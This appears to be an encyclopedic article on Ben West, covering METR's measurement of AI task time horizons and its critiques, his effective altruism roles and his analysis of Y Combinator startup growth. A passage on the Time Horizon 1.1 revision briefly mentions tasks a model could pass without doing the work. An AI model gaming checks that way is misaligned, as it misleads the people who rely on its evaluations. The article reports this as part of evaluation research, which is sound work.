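# Ben West on AI task time horizons and effective altruism strategy

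## Ben West and the measurement of AI by task length

Ben West is a software entrepreneur and AI researcher who has also helped lead and advise the effective altruism movement. His best-known research, which he led with Thomas Kwa at the research nonprofit METR, measures AI progress by the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that this length had been doubling about every seven months.

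West came to this work from healthcare software. According to METR's staff page *Ben West*, he was the architect of an analytics platform used by almost every major US healthcare organisation. He also founded two companies, Health eFilings and Statistok, which other firms later bought.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. West attended his first EA conference in 2014. In early 2023 the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the EA community, stepped down, and West took over the minimum of his duties as "Transition Coordinator". That April CEA made him its interim managing director. In CEA's *Ben West appointed as Interim Managing Director* (2023), he gave his local group as an example of what he valued in the movement. It had only about ten core members, yet some of them went on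 to run corporate animal-welfare campaigns, develop meat alternatives or work for grantmakers. He did not feel able to commit to the four or more years he thought a permanent director should serve. In December, *Zach Robinson will be CEA's next CEO* (West, Rose and colleagues, 2023) announced his successor. West has also written about the movement's strategy on its online forum, notably in "Third Wave Effective Altruism".

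METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI systems can do and the risks that follow. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2022. Kwa and West share equal credit for the task-length paper, which Kwa and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. West now lists both CEA and METR among his former employers. METR has continued to update its measurements, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026).

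### The trouble with ordinary benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models, usually by the percentage of tasks each model gets right. In a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the paper, described how benchmarks stop being informative. Models do badly on a new benchmark at first, but developers improve them and scores eventually reach 100%, or a lower maximum if some questions contain errors. Researchers call this saturation, and once it happens the scores no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

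Kwa and colleagues also complained that many benchmarks consist of artificial problems that nobody would pay to have solved, and that some benchmark authors select questions that the best current models get wrong, which makes AI look weaker relative to humans than it is. They also objected that different benchmarks share no common scale. A test easy enough for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, reveals little about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. To measure progress between the two models, people had to judge intuitively how much harder the newer tests were.

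The paper rated every task by how long it takes a skilled person. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had proposed expressing AI capabilities this way in 2023. Seconds, minutes and hours are on the same scale, so one chart can show both the weakest and the strongest models. Time also has a meaning outside the test. METR argued in its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that this makes benchmarks more useful for forecasting, because a reader can picture a month-long project more easily than a score of 63%.

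Time may not be the right thing to measure. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that people who can multiply two-digit numbers by hand need a couple of minutes to do it, and those who can solve a simple differential equation may need about as long, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that leaving out expertise was partly the intention. Models were already solving olympiad problems that few people can solve, but still failing at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. He suggested that without expertise, length may come closer to the number of steps a task requires, and so to something like agency. He called this speculative, and one of his own examples fits it badly. Finding a collision in a modified version of an old hashing algorithm takes people many hours, but perhaps more because of the knowledge it requires than the number of steps.

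### The tasks and the people who timed them

The team assembled 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a METR benchmark that West also helped write, supplied 97 tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. The remaining 66 were new single-step tasks, which the team named Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) and which take between one and 30 seconds. The team included them so that the oldest models could pass some tasks.

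In one multiple-choice task of about three seconds, the solver picks which of the files "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md" is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, the solver writes a Python script to convert data from one format to another and must infer the conversion rules from example files. In an eight-hour task, the solver writes custom code for a graphics processor to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data, with a target of a thirtyfold improvement.

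To establish how long the tasks take humans, METR then used 807 attempts by skilled people, whom it calls baseliners, totaling 2,529 hours of work. For the longer tasks, it hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web application, because the ordinary set-up added seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, too much for timing a two-second task. Researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable human times.

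When several people completed a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the n times multiplied together. If three people need one hour, one hour and eight hours, the ordinary average is three hours and 20 minutes, but the geometric mean is two hours because one very slow person counts for less. Nine months after the paper came out, one of its main authors wrote in a note for METR that ordinary averages would have made the times about 25% longer.

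In RE-Bench, by contrast, baseliners had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so those tasks are eight hours long by definition. The pass mark was the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### From success rates to a time horizon

The team tested 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025, and four that were slightly behind the frontier. For the longer tasks, each model ran inside a scaffold, a program that lets it issue commands, see the results and try again. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and software scored the attempts. When a task produced a graded score, the researchers converted it to a pass or fail, using human performance as the threshold.

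Every model now had a record of passes and fails on tasks of known human length. To summarise that record, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure finds h and β separately for each model. The time horizon, h, is the length of task that the model completes half the time, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The paper does not specify the base of the logarithm. Base 2 is convenient because each unit is then one doubling of task length, and a different base would only rescale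 β.

If a model had a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, a 15-minute task would be two doublings shorter than its horizon, so its chance of success would be σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%. A four-hour task would be two doublings longer than the horizon, so its chance would be σ(−1.2), or about 23%.

| Human time for the task | Doublings from the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 3 shorter | 86% |
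| 15 minutes | 2 shorter | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 1 shorter | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 longer | 35% |
| 4 hours | 2 longer | 23% |
| 8 hours | 3 longer | 14% |

The same curve gives horizons for other levels of reliability. Success reaches 80% where β × (log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. For the invented model, that is 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, at roughly 12 minutes. This gap is typical of the real models in the paper, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. An 80% figure is not an independent measurement, though, because the curve has only two adjustable values and cannot bend separately at its top and bottom. As a result, according to the METR note, a model that gets better at very long tasks can come out with a lower 80% horizon.

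The method resembles item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. Test designers usually work out how hard a question is from who gets it right. Kwa and colleagues instead fixed each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time humans take to do it, and estimated only each model's ability. They also gave each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that large families wouldn't dominate the result. A family of nine related tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated ones.

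All this assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The data broadly support this, since human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in how often models succeed. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed for a more flexible relationship, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may be partly because of how people spent their time. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 human attempts and saw that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

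METR also found an error in how it fitted the curves. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that a penalty on steep curves, commonly used to keep estimates stable, had made all of METR's curves slightly too shallow. This inflated the horizons of the strongest models, because they pass most of the tasks and a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. It tended to shrink the horizons of the weakest models. METR corrected its published figures in March 2026.

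### What a time horizon does not mean

A time horizon of two hours describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long it takes a person. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, as METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, states explicitly. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error.

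An agent can run for a long time without having a long time horizon. If it solves a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, METR's definition still counts them as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could have divided the work. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

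The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's reliability varies from one task to another. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed on another third, and its results on the rest varied from one attempt to the next. A manager with a two-hour job to hand over therefore cannot treat 50% as the chance of success on that particular job. Some work is also worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

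### The attempts that failed

The human times are based only on successful attempts. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for excluding the failures. They would have needed far more attempts per task to estimate how the chance of success grows with time. They also thought that many people failed for reasons that do not apply to models: some lacked the particular expertise, others got bored, and the pay scheme rewarded contractors for guessing quickly or giving up early so that they could move on to another task.

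Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, one in two hours and the other in four and a half, and the remaining two stop after six hours without finishing. The geometric mean of the successful times is three hours, half as long as the unsuccessful pair worked. A model that passes the task gets credit for three hours of human work, which is probably too little.

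Medical statisticians handle a similar problem with survival analysis, in which a patient who leaves a study after six months still counts as having survived at least that long. An abandoned attempt would likewise count as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. That correction may be too large if boredom and the pay scheme explain many of the failures. In the other direction, METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job, because its baseliners lacked the background knowledge that an employee has.

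An error that affects all tasks by the same proportion does not distort the trend. If every task took twice as long as its rating, GPT-2's horizon would rise from two seconds to four and that of o3, the strongest model in the paper, from 110 minutes to 220, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend, and Kwa and colleagues expected this error to grow because often fewer than half of the human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. They warned that they might therefore be understating the pace of progress. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The data could not show whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would also make long tasks look too short.

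## The doubling trend, the objections to it and the later data

When METR first released the task-length paper in March 2025, the strongest model in it was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about 50 minutes. A later version added o3. GPT-2 had managed tasks of about two seconds in 2019. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. They found that horizons had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days), which is slightly more than tripling each year.

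The 80% horizon, around 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubled every 213 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. This only weakly confirms the trend, since both horizons come from the same fitted curves.

Progress may have sped up in 2024. The doubling time for models released that year was only about three months, but the researchers had just six models from 2024 and early 2025 and put much less trust in this figure. They suggested that developers had begun using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to train models to take many actions in a row. This training might keep producing improvements, or it might be a one-time gain.

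The researchers also classified 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its attempts, and o1 did so in two. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, though the tasks it failed were harder than GPT-4's.

### The projection to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of one month, which they counted as 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often need about that long to become useful in a new job, so an AI with this horizon might pick up the same background knowledge.

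They illustrated the calculation with o1, whose horizon was 39 minutes. A month is about 257 times as long, or eight doublings, which would take 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching a month would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years. The date therefore depends far more on the slope of the line than on the horizon of any one model.

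Their full analysis gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. When they used only the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. These ranges reflect noise in the past data. They said most of their uncertainty was about whether the tasks resemble real work and whether the growth rate would change. They expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up growth.

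### How the authors checked the trend

The authors first measured the trend without the very short tasks, using only models from 2023 onwards. That gave a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days they found after adding the short tasks and older models.

Kwa and colleagues then applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from large open-source software projects. Horizons again grew exponentially, but doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They questioned the faster figure because the times in SWE-bench Verified are estimates by annotators, who underestimated how long the easiest problems take. This makes weak models' horizons too short, so later growth looks too fast.

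Real work is often less tidy than a benchmark, so the team scored its longer tasks for messiness. Each task got one point for each of 16 features it had, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above eight, while the team thought that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15. Each extra point lowered success by roughly 8%, after allowing for task length. But models improved about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. In both halves, success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points from January 2023. This is good evidence against a plateau at moderate messiness, but the suite had no task as messy as a research project.

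Finally, the team tried three models on five problems in METR's own code that its staff had needed to fix anyway. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as their horizons predicted when task length was based on the contractors' times, but worse when it was based on the maintainers' times. A one-hour horizon based on contractors' times would correspond to work that an experienced maintainer finishes in three to 12 minutes. Five problems is a small sample, but the gap is so large that it is hard to read a horizon as the length of job an AI could take over from an established employee.

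### Few long tasks and wide error bars

For most of 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. This small number of tasks was the main objection in *How to game the METR plot*, an online essay written after METR tested Claude Opus 4.5. A few extra successes on long tasks, through luck or because a developer had trained on similar problems, could raise a model's horizon considerably. METR keeps most of its tasks private to make such training less likely, but developers could still train on the same kinds of problem.

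Kwa largely accepted the point about the number of tasks. In his January 2026 note for METR, he wrote that about 170 tasks had been enough for the original paper, but that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Kwa said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% better than the last.

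He replied that the paper set out to estimate the slope, which barely changes if an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon together. The horizons also range from two seconds to 50 minutes, which is more than ten doublings, so an error of a factor of two in one model's horizon amounts to only one of them. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis likewise found that the doubling times were stable but the horizons were much less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

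This defence is stronger for the trend since 2019 than for any recent change of pace, because a recent change covers fewer doublings and depends on the longest tasks. Kwa passed on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR has only estimated how long most of those tasks take humans. If the estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

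### Are the tasks too unlike real work?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* described how widely researchers and businesspeople share METR's chart, often implying that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The chart mostly covers software tasks that a program can score. In METR's tasks, a single mistake rarely causes failure, the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it, and there are no other people or AI agents to work with or against.

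Kwa shares much of this worry. Developers can train models on anything a program can grade, so METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do to avoid overstating real performance. He also noted that horizons vary between fields. They are similar in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. On another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, OpenAI found that the price of a software job did not predict whether a model could do it. That is odd if price tracks the hours required, and Kwa said he still did not know the reason.

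*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used more direct evidence, data from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. It compared these data with METR-style horizons estimated from models' scores on ECI, an index combining many benchmarks. For the same models, the estimated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap was larger against the best model of September 2026, which had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with internal figures of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

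Critics replied that ECI may be the wrong measure and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. METR's experiment with contractors and maintainers suggests another explanation. If the companies measured tasks by how long their own employees would need, one would expect a gap of five to 18 times from background knowledge alone.

For forecasting, the size of the gap matters less than whether it stays constant. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings. It would delay any milestone by about three years if horizons double every seven months, or by 18 months if they double every 3.6 months, but the growth rate would be the same. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continues, METR's doubling rate does not describe progress on real research work. Four months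 of data from one company is limited evidence, but it challenges the trend more seriously than the size of the gap does.

### Modelling choices and Time Horizon 1.1

*How to game the METR plot* also objected to the S-shaped curve that METR fits to each model's results. Plain accuracy on HCAST already predicts the same steady trend, so the curve may add little. This is compatible with Kwa's description of a time horizon as a way to convert benchmark performance into human terms. The conversion still depends on the curve, though, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20% when METR corrected its fitting error.

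Fithian found that among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. This may explain part of the speed-up in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about six minutes, and nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached roughly an hour, so the best models crossed most of that range in that time. Fithian's finding cannot explain the growth since then, because outside that range difficulty rises almost steadily with the logarithm of human time.

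Changing the tasks made a bigger difference than most changes to the statistics. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could pass without doing the work. It also retested 14 models.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
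|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the top row agree partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused their old horizons. The new tasks made progress from 2023 onwards look considerably faster. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time measured for the same models can therefore differ noticeably between two reasonable sets of tasks.

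The revision made the newest results more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but people had completed timed attempts at only five of those 31.

### The November 2026 results

The larger suite soon stopped being hard for new models. In March 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that such a wide interval made it very difficult to tell strong models apart. In January she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too conservative.

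METR then built harder tasks. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, close to Cotra's original guess.

On the seven-month trend, a horizon of about one hour in March 2025 would have doubled just under three times by November 2026, reaching about seven hours rather than 27. Going from one hour to 27 takes almost five doublings, or one every 4.2 months on average. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months, but the one-hour and 27-hour horizons come from different task suites, so neither comparison is exact.

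A one-month horizon of 167 hours is about 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Reaching it would take nine or ten months at the new rate, until around September 2027, and about 18 months at the old one, until around the middle of 2028. Both dates are earlier than the range in the 2025 paper. They are extrapolations, not forecasts, since the growth rate could change in either direction. An AI that could do every task people can do would have an infinite horizon, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such a system arrived. Kwa pointed out that in one prominent forecasting model, changing the assumption about how quickly this happens can move the predicted arrival of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

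Models did less well on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR saw improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but a 27-hour horizon on checkable software work is little evidence of whether a model can choose a good research question.

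Even so, AI may already be helping to speed up AI progress, which the 2025 paper predicted would happen once horizons reached tens of hours. In a heavily redacted study published earlier in November, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

### West's question to Toby Ord

In February 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord answered questions on the EA Forum about his essays on scaling, or improving AI by using more computing power. Ord argued that steady gains were coming from exponentially growing inputs, and that scaling would soon contribute perhaps half as much to progress as it had since 2020. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, West asked him what evidence would count against this view.

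West put the question in terms of S-curves. A technique often brings slow gains, then rapid ones, and then levels off, but overall progress can continue if a new technique takes over in time. West asked whether continued straight-line progress in capabilities through the end of 2026 would be evidence that developers had found a new S-curve.

Ord expected only a little slowing in 2026, and appreciable slowing from 2027. Developers could still increase the computing power used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched the amount used for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He thought they could then manage another tenfold increase. He also said METR's horizons might keep rising because companies were spending more on running each model, a cost that the chart does not show. The rapid growth METR reported in November is therefore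 only slight evidence against his view, and results from 2027 will test it much better.

Cost was not a serious constraint in the original paper. More than 80% of the successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, at about $144 an hour. Earlier in the thread, West had asked whether anyone had evidence on how a model's value changes with its abilities. West thought it too simple to reason that, at a constant hourly wage, a task that takes a person twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, so doubling a model's horizon could not justify more than doubling its cost.

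Ord added that reinforcement learning mainly improves abilities that developers can check automatically and care enough about to train. He therefore thought benchmark scores had become a poorer guide to a model's other abilities. METR's November results on judgment fit that view better than its 27-hour horizon does.

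## Startup growth and exhausted tests as checks on AI progress

West has also looked for signs of AI progress outside benchmarks, in how fast startups grow. In August 2025 he had a personal reason to do so, because people had asked him to consider going back to earning to give, which means taking well-paid work or founding a company to donate the proceeds. He was thinking about founding another company, but startups usually take six to ten years to go public or find a buyer, which is a problem for a founder who expects AI to automate all human labour in less than ten years. If AI made startups grow faster, the founder might have money to donate before then.

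West studied companies from Y Combinator, a startup accelerator that invests in groups of young companies, called batches, and puts them through a three-month programme. Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe all went through it. Its chief executive, Garry Tan, had said that generative AI was making recent batches the fastest-growing in its history. In *Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow more quickly* (2025), West found that companies had, if anything, grown more slowly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

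### How West measured growth

West collected a list of every company Y Combinator had backed and used an AI model, Claude Haiku 3.5, to search the web for each company's valuation in each year after the programme. He converted the figures to June 2025 dollars, checked a random sample and verified the top companies by hand. He could not reliably tell how much each company used AI, so he compared batches from before and after ChatGPT's release.

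| | Batches before 2023 | Batches from 2023 on |
|---|---|---|
| Average valuation one year after the programme | $13.3M | $7.9M |
| Average valuation two years after | $46.1M | $13.3M |
| Companies in the top 20 after one year | 19 | 1 |
| Companies in the top 20 after two years | 19 | 1 |

The later company was Tennr in the two-year list (15th place, at $605 million) and Legora in the one-year list (sixth place, at $675 million). Both are generative AI companies.

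West trusted the top-20 lists more than the averages because large companies tend to disclose their valuations and small ones often don't. The two-year list is still weak evidence, because later batches made up only 16% of the companies with two-year data. If they had done as well as earlier batches, about three of their companies would be expected on the list, and there would be about a 15% chance of one or none making it. The one-year list is much stronger evidence, because later batches made up 34% of the companies with one-year data. On the same assumption, about seven of their companies would be expected on the list, and the chance of one or none making it would be only about 0.3%.

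Some of the valuations were probably wrong, because the model sometimes gave one company's valuation to another with a similar name. At least three companies from the accelerator are called Apollo, for example. West guessed that these mistakes mostly inflated the valuations of newer companies. If so, correcting them would strengthen his result.

### Tan's claim of 10% growth a week

In March 2025 Tan told CNBC that the whole batch had been growing by 10% a week, not just its best one or two companies. Newsio's *Y Combinator startups are fastest growing, most profitable in fund history* (2025), which reposted the story, quoted him as saying this had never happened before in early-stage venture investing. West complained that Tan had not specified what was growing. In an interview that October, published as Mixergy's *Garry Tan* (2025), Tan said that startups' revenue had typically grown by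 2% to 4% a week during the programme and was now growing by 10% to 20%.

Weekly rates compound quickly:

| Weekly growth | After 12 weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 4% | 1.6 times | 7.7 times |
| 10% | 3.1 times | 142 times |
| 20% | 8.9 times | about 13,100 times |

A company earning $10,000 a month and growing 10% a week would earn about $31,000 a month after a 12-week programme and $1.4 million a month after a year. Few companies could grow that fast for a year, and Tan's figure covers a short period in which a startup may have only a handful of customers. Growing from ten customers to 31 is impressive but is weak evidence of what the company will be worth in two years.

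Tan's claim and West's finding could therefore both be true. AnthonyC, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, made this point and suggested that AI might help a startup reach its first revenue sooner but also help competitors copy its product. Investors would then pay less for the same revenue, because the company would have less of a lead to protect. West replied that Tan's claim was probably technically true but did not show that companies were growing quickly in a more meaningful sense.

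The two men were also mostly describing different companies. A reader on the EA Forum pointed out that Tan had made his claim only about the batches of summer 2024, autumn 2024 and winter 2025, and West agreed. By August 2025 the earliest of those companies were at most reaching their first anniversary, so none could have had a two-year valuation. West's study is better evidence about startups founded around the time of ChatGPT than about those Tan was praising. West accepted that it might be too early to see an effect, which was why he had put "yet" in his title. *What's working for YC companies*, a separate count of the first four batches after ChatGPT, reports that only 24 of the 998 companies had announced a Series A, usually a startup's first large funding round. Most had not yet had the 18 months or so that this typically takes.

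### Interest rates and startups outside the accelerator

Valuations also depend on how much money investors have and what else they could do with it. Ten of the 20 companies on West's two-year list came from batches between winter 2019 and winter 2021. They reached their second anniversary between 2021 and early 2023, which included a boom in startup investment. Companies from 2023 onwards raised money when interest rates were much higher.

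West did not adjust for this. He argued that even on the most favourable reading, AI had helped startups less than higher interest rates and other factors had hurt them, so the benefit must be fairly small. That conclusion does not follow, because the harm may have been large. The average two-year valuation fell by 71%. If other factors alone would have cut it by 86%, AI roughly doubled what it would otherwise have been.

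Y Combinator companies may also be a poor sample of AI startups. West noted that most of the best-known ones, including Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, did not go through the accelerator. A founder from its summer 2024 batch, commenting on the study on LessWrong, thought it had chosen AI companies badly, favouring startups that build elaborate software around a model so that the model can do work it can't yet do alone, such as a company's accounting. The next model often makes that software unnecessary. The founder said the accelerator had backed about five companies that review programmers' code, a job that a general-purpose coding agent now did better.

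According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), Anthropic's revenue grew by around 800% in 2025, then tripled in one quarter of 2026. But the leading AI companies are rare successes, and their growth shows little about a new founder's prospects. West could not think of many startups, inside or outside the accelerator, that had sold for more than $1 billion within four years of their founding. He said he had not checked whether such sales used to be even rarer.

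Other data on startups conflict. The payments company Stripe found that AI companies were growing revenue faster than earlier companies had. West suggested that Stripe's leading companies were better than Y Combinator's, and that AI companies keep less of each dollar of revenue because running models is expensive. Investors valued Cursor at only about 20 times its revenue despite its very fast growth, which he took as some evidence for the second explanation. In 2025, data from Carta, which manages share ownership for startups, seemed to support West, showing that companies were taking longer to raise their first rounds and that the average deal was shrinking. But by March 2026, Carta's *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* (Walker, 2026) reported record revenue growth at startups built around AI. These companies were spending as much as before, but less of it on salaries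 and more on running models.

The evidence on revenue now favours Tan. But revenue matters to a founder who wants to donate the proceeds of a sale only if it raises the price or brings the sale forward, and West's study is still more relevant to price and timing.

### The follow-up and its correction

West returned to the subject in a second post, now titled "YCombinator companies still aren't growing much faster due to AI". He thought newer companies were arguably growing slightly faster than those from before 2023, and mentioned AfterQuery, which had reached a $1 billion valuation faster than any other YCombinator company. But the difference in growth was small compared with how much startups vary.

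The original title did not include the word "much". When a reader named Dan questioned it, West explained that he had meant only that the data were consistent with no difference. He then asked Claude Opus to check. In its analysis, none of the measures in his post showed a statistically significant difference. But after an adjustment for companies' ages, those founded after ChatGPT were worth about 1.5 times as much on a logarithmic scale. A gap at least that large would appear about once in a thousand tries if there were no real difference (p = 0.001). The result remained significant after a correction for testing several measures, and West changed the title.

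A logarithmic scale can reveal a difference between groups of companies that ordinary averages hide, because one very large company can dominate an ordinary average. Suppose that 99 companies are worth $10 million each and one is worth $4 billion. Their average value is about $50 million, but without the largest company it would be $10 million. The geometric mean, which a logarithmic comparison uses, is $10.6 million with the largest company and $10 million without it. The 1.5-fold difference is therefore best read as describing typical companies. The ordinary average matters more for maximising donations, since most of the money comes from the few largest successes, and West found no clear change in that average.

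It is also unclear how much sooner a founder would get paid. Suppose a company doubles in value every year and would normally sell after eight years. A one-time 1.5-fold increase in its value would bring the sale forward by about seven months. If the company instead gained that increase over its first two years and kept growing at the faster rate, it would reach the same value after a little over six years. Even that would help only modestly someone who expects full automation within the decade.

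The difference may not be due to AI. An investor's newsletter, *YC's Record Breaking W26 Demo Day Recap*, defended the higher prices investors now pay for companies leaving the programme by saying that startups were growing by an average of 14% a week. If investors are instead overexcited about AI, valuations could rise without companies becoming more successful. When a commenter asked why AI had not raised startups' valuations if it made developers ten times as productive, West questioned whether the premise was true. He repeated that Stripe's data suggested otherwise and said he had not found a dataset good enough to settle the question.

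### Do 95% of companies get nothing from AI?

West was just as critical of the claim, widely attributed to an MIT Media Lab study, that 95% of companies that adopt AI get no significant return. When an EA Forum post repeated it, West replied that the post had the wrong denominator. The study found that 5% of all companies, including those that had never adopted AI, had an executive who reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit from an AI tool built for a specific task.

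If 20 of 100 companies try an AI tool and five of them see a lasting benefit, the success rate is 5% among all companies but 25% among those that tried it. Counting the other 80 as failures treats companies that never used the tool as if they had used it and gained nothing.

Yarrow Bouchard, another Forum user, responded with quotations from the study. West conceded that the study's wording encouraged the misreading, since it stated that 95% of organisations were getting zero return and left out the necessary caveats. He thought a fairer summary was that executives reported 80% of their trials of large language models as successful. However, that figure concerns general-purpose models rather than specialised tools, and managers who approved a trial may be inclined to call it a success. The study is poor evidence that AI fails most of its adopters, and it also does not show that AI makes them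 much money.

### "The AI Eval Singularity is Near"

Researchers who test AI directly face a different problem, because models are outgrowing the tests. In "The AI Eval Singularity is Near" (2026), a short note on the EA Forum, West argued that AI capabilities double every four to seven months while people's ability to measure them grows much more slowly, so testers will eventually be unable to keep up. He thought this had more or less happened already in cybersecurity, AI research and development, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He added that it might be temporary, but that testers seemed worried.

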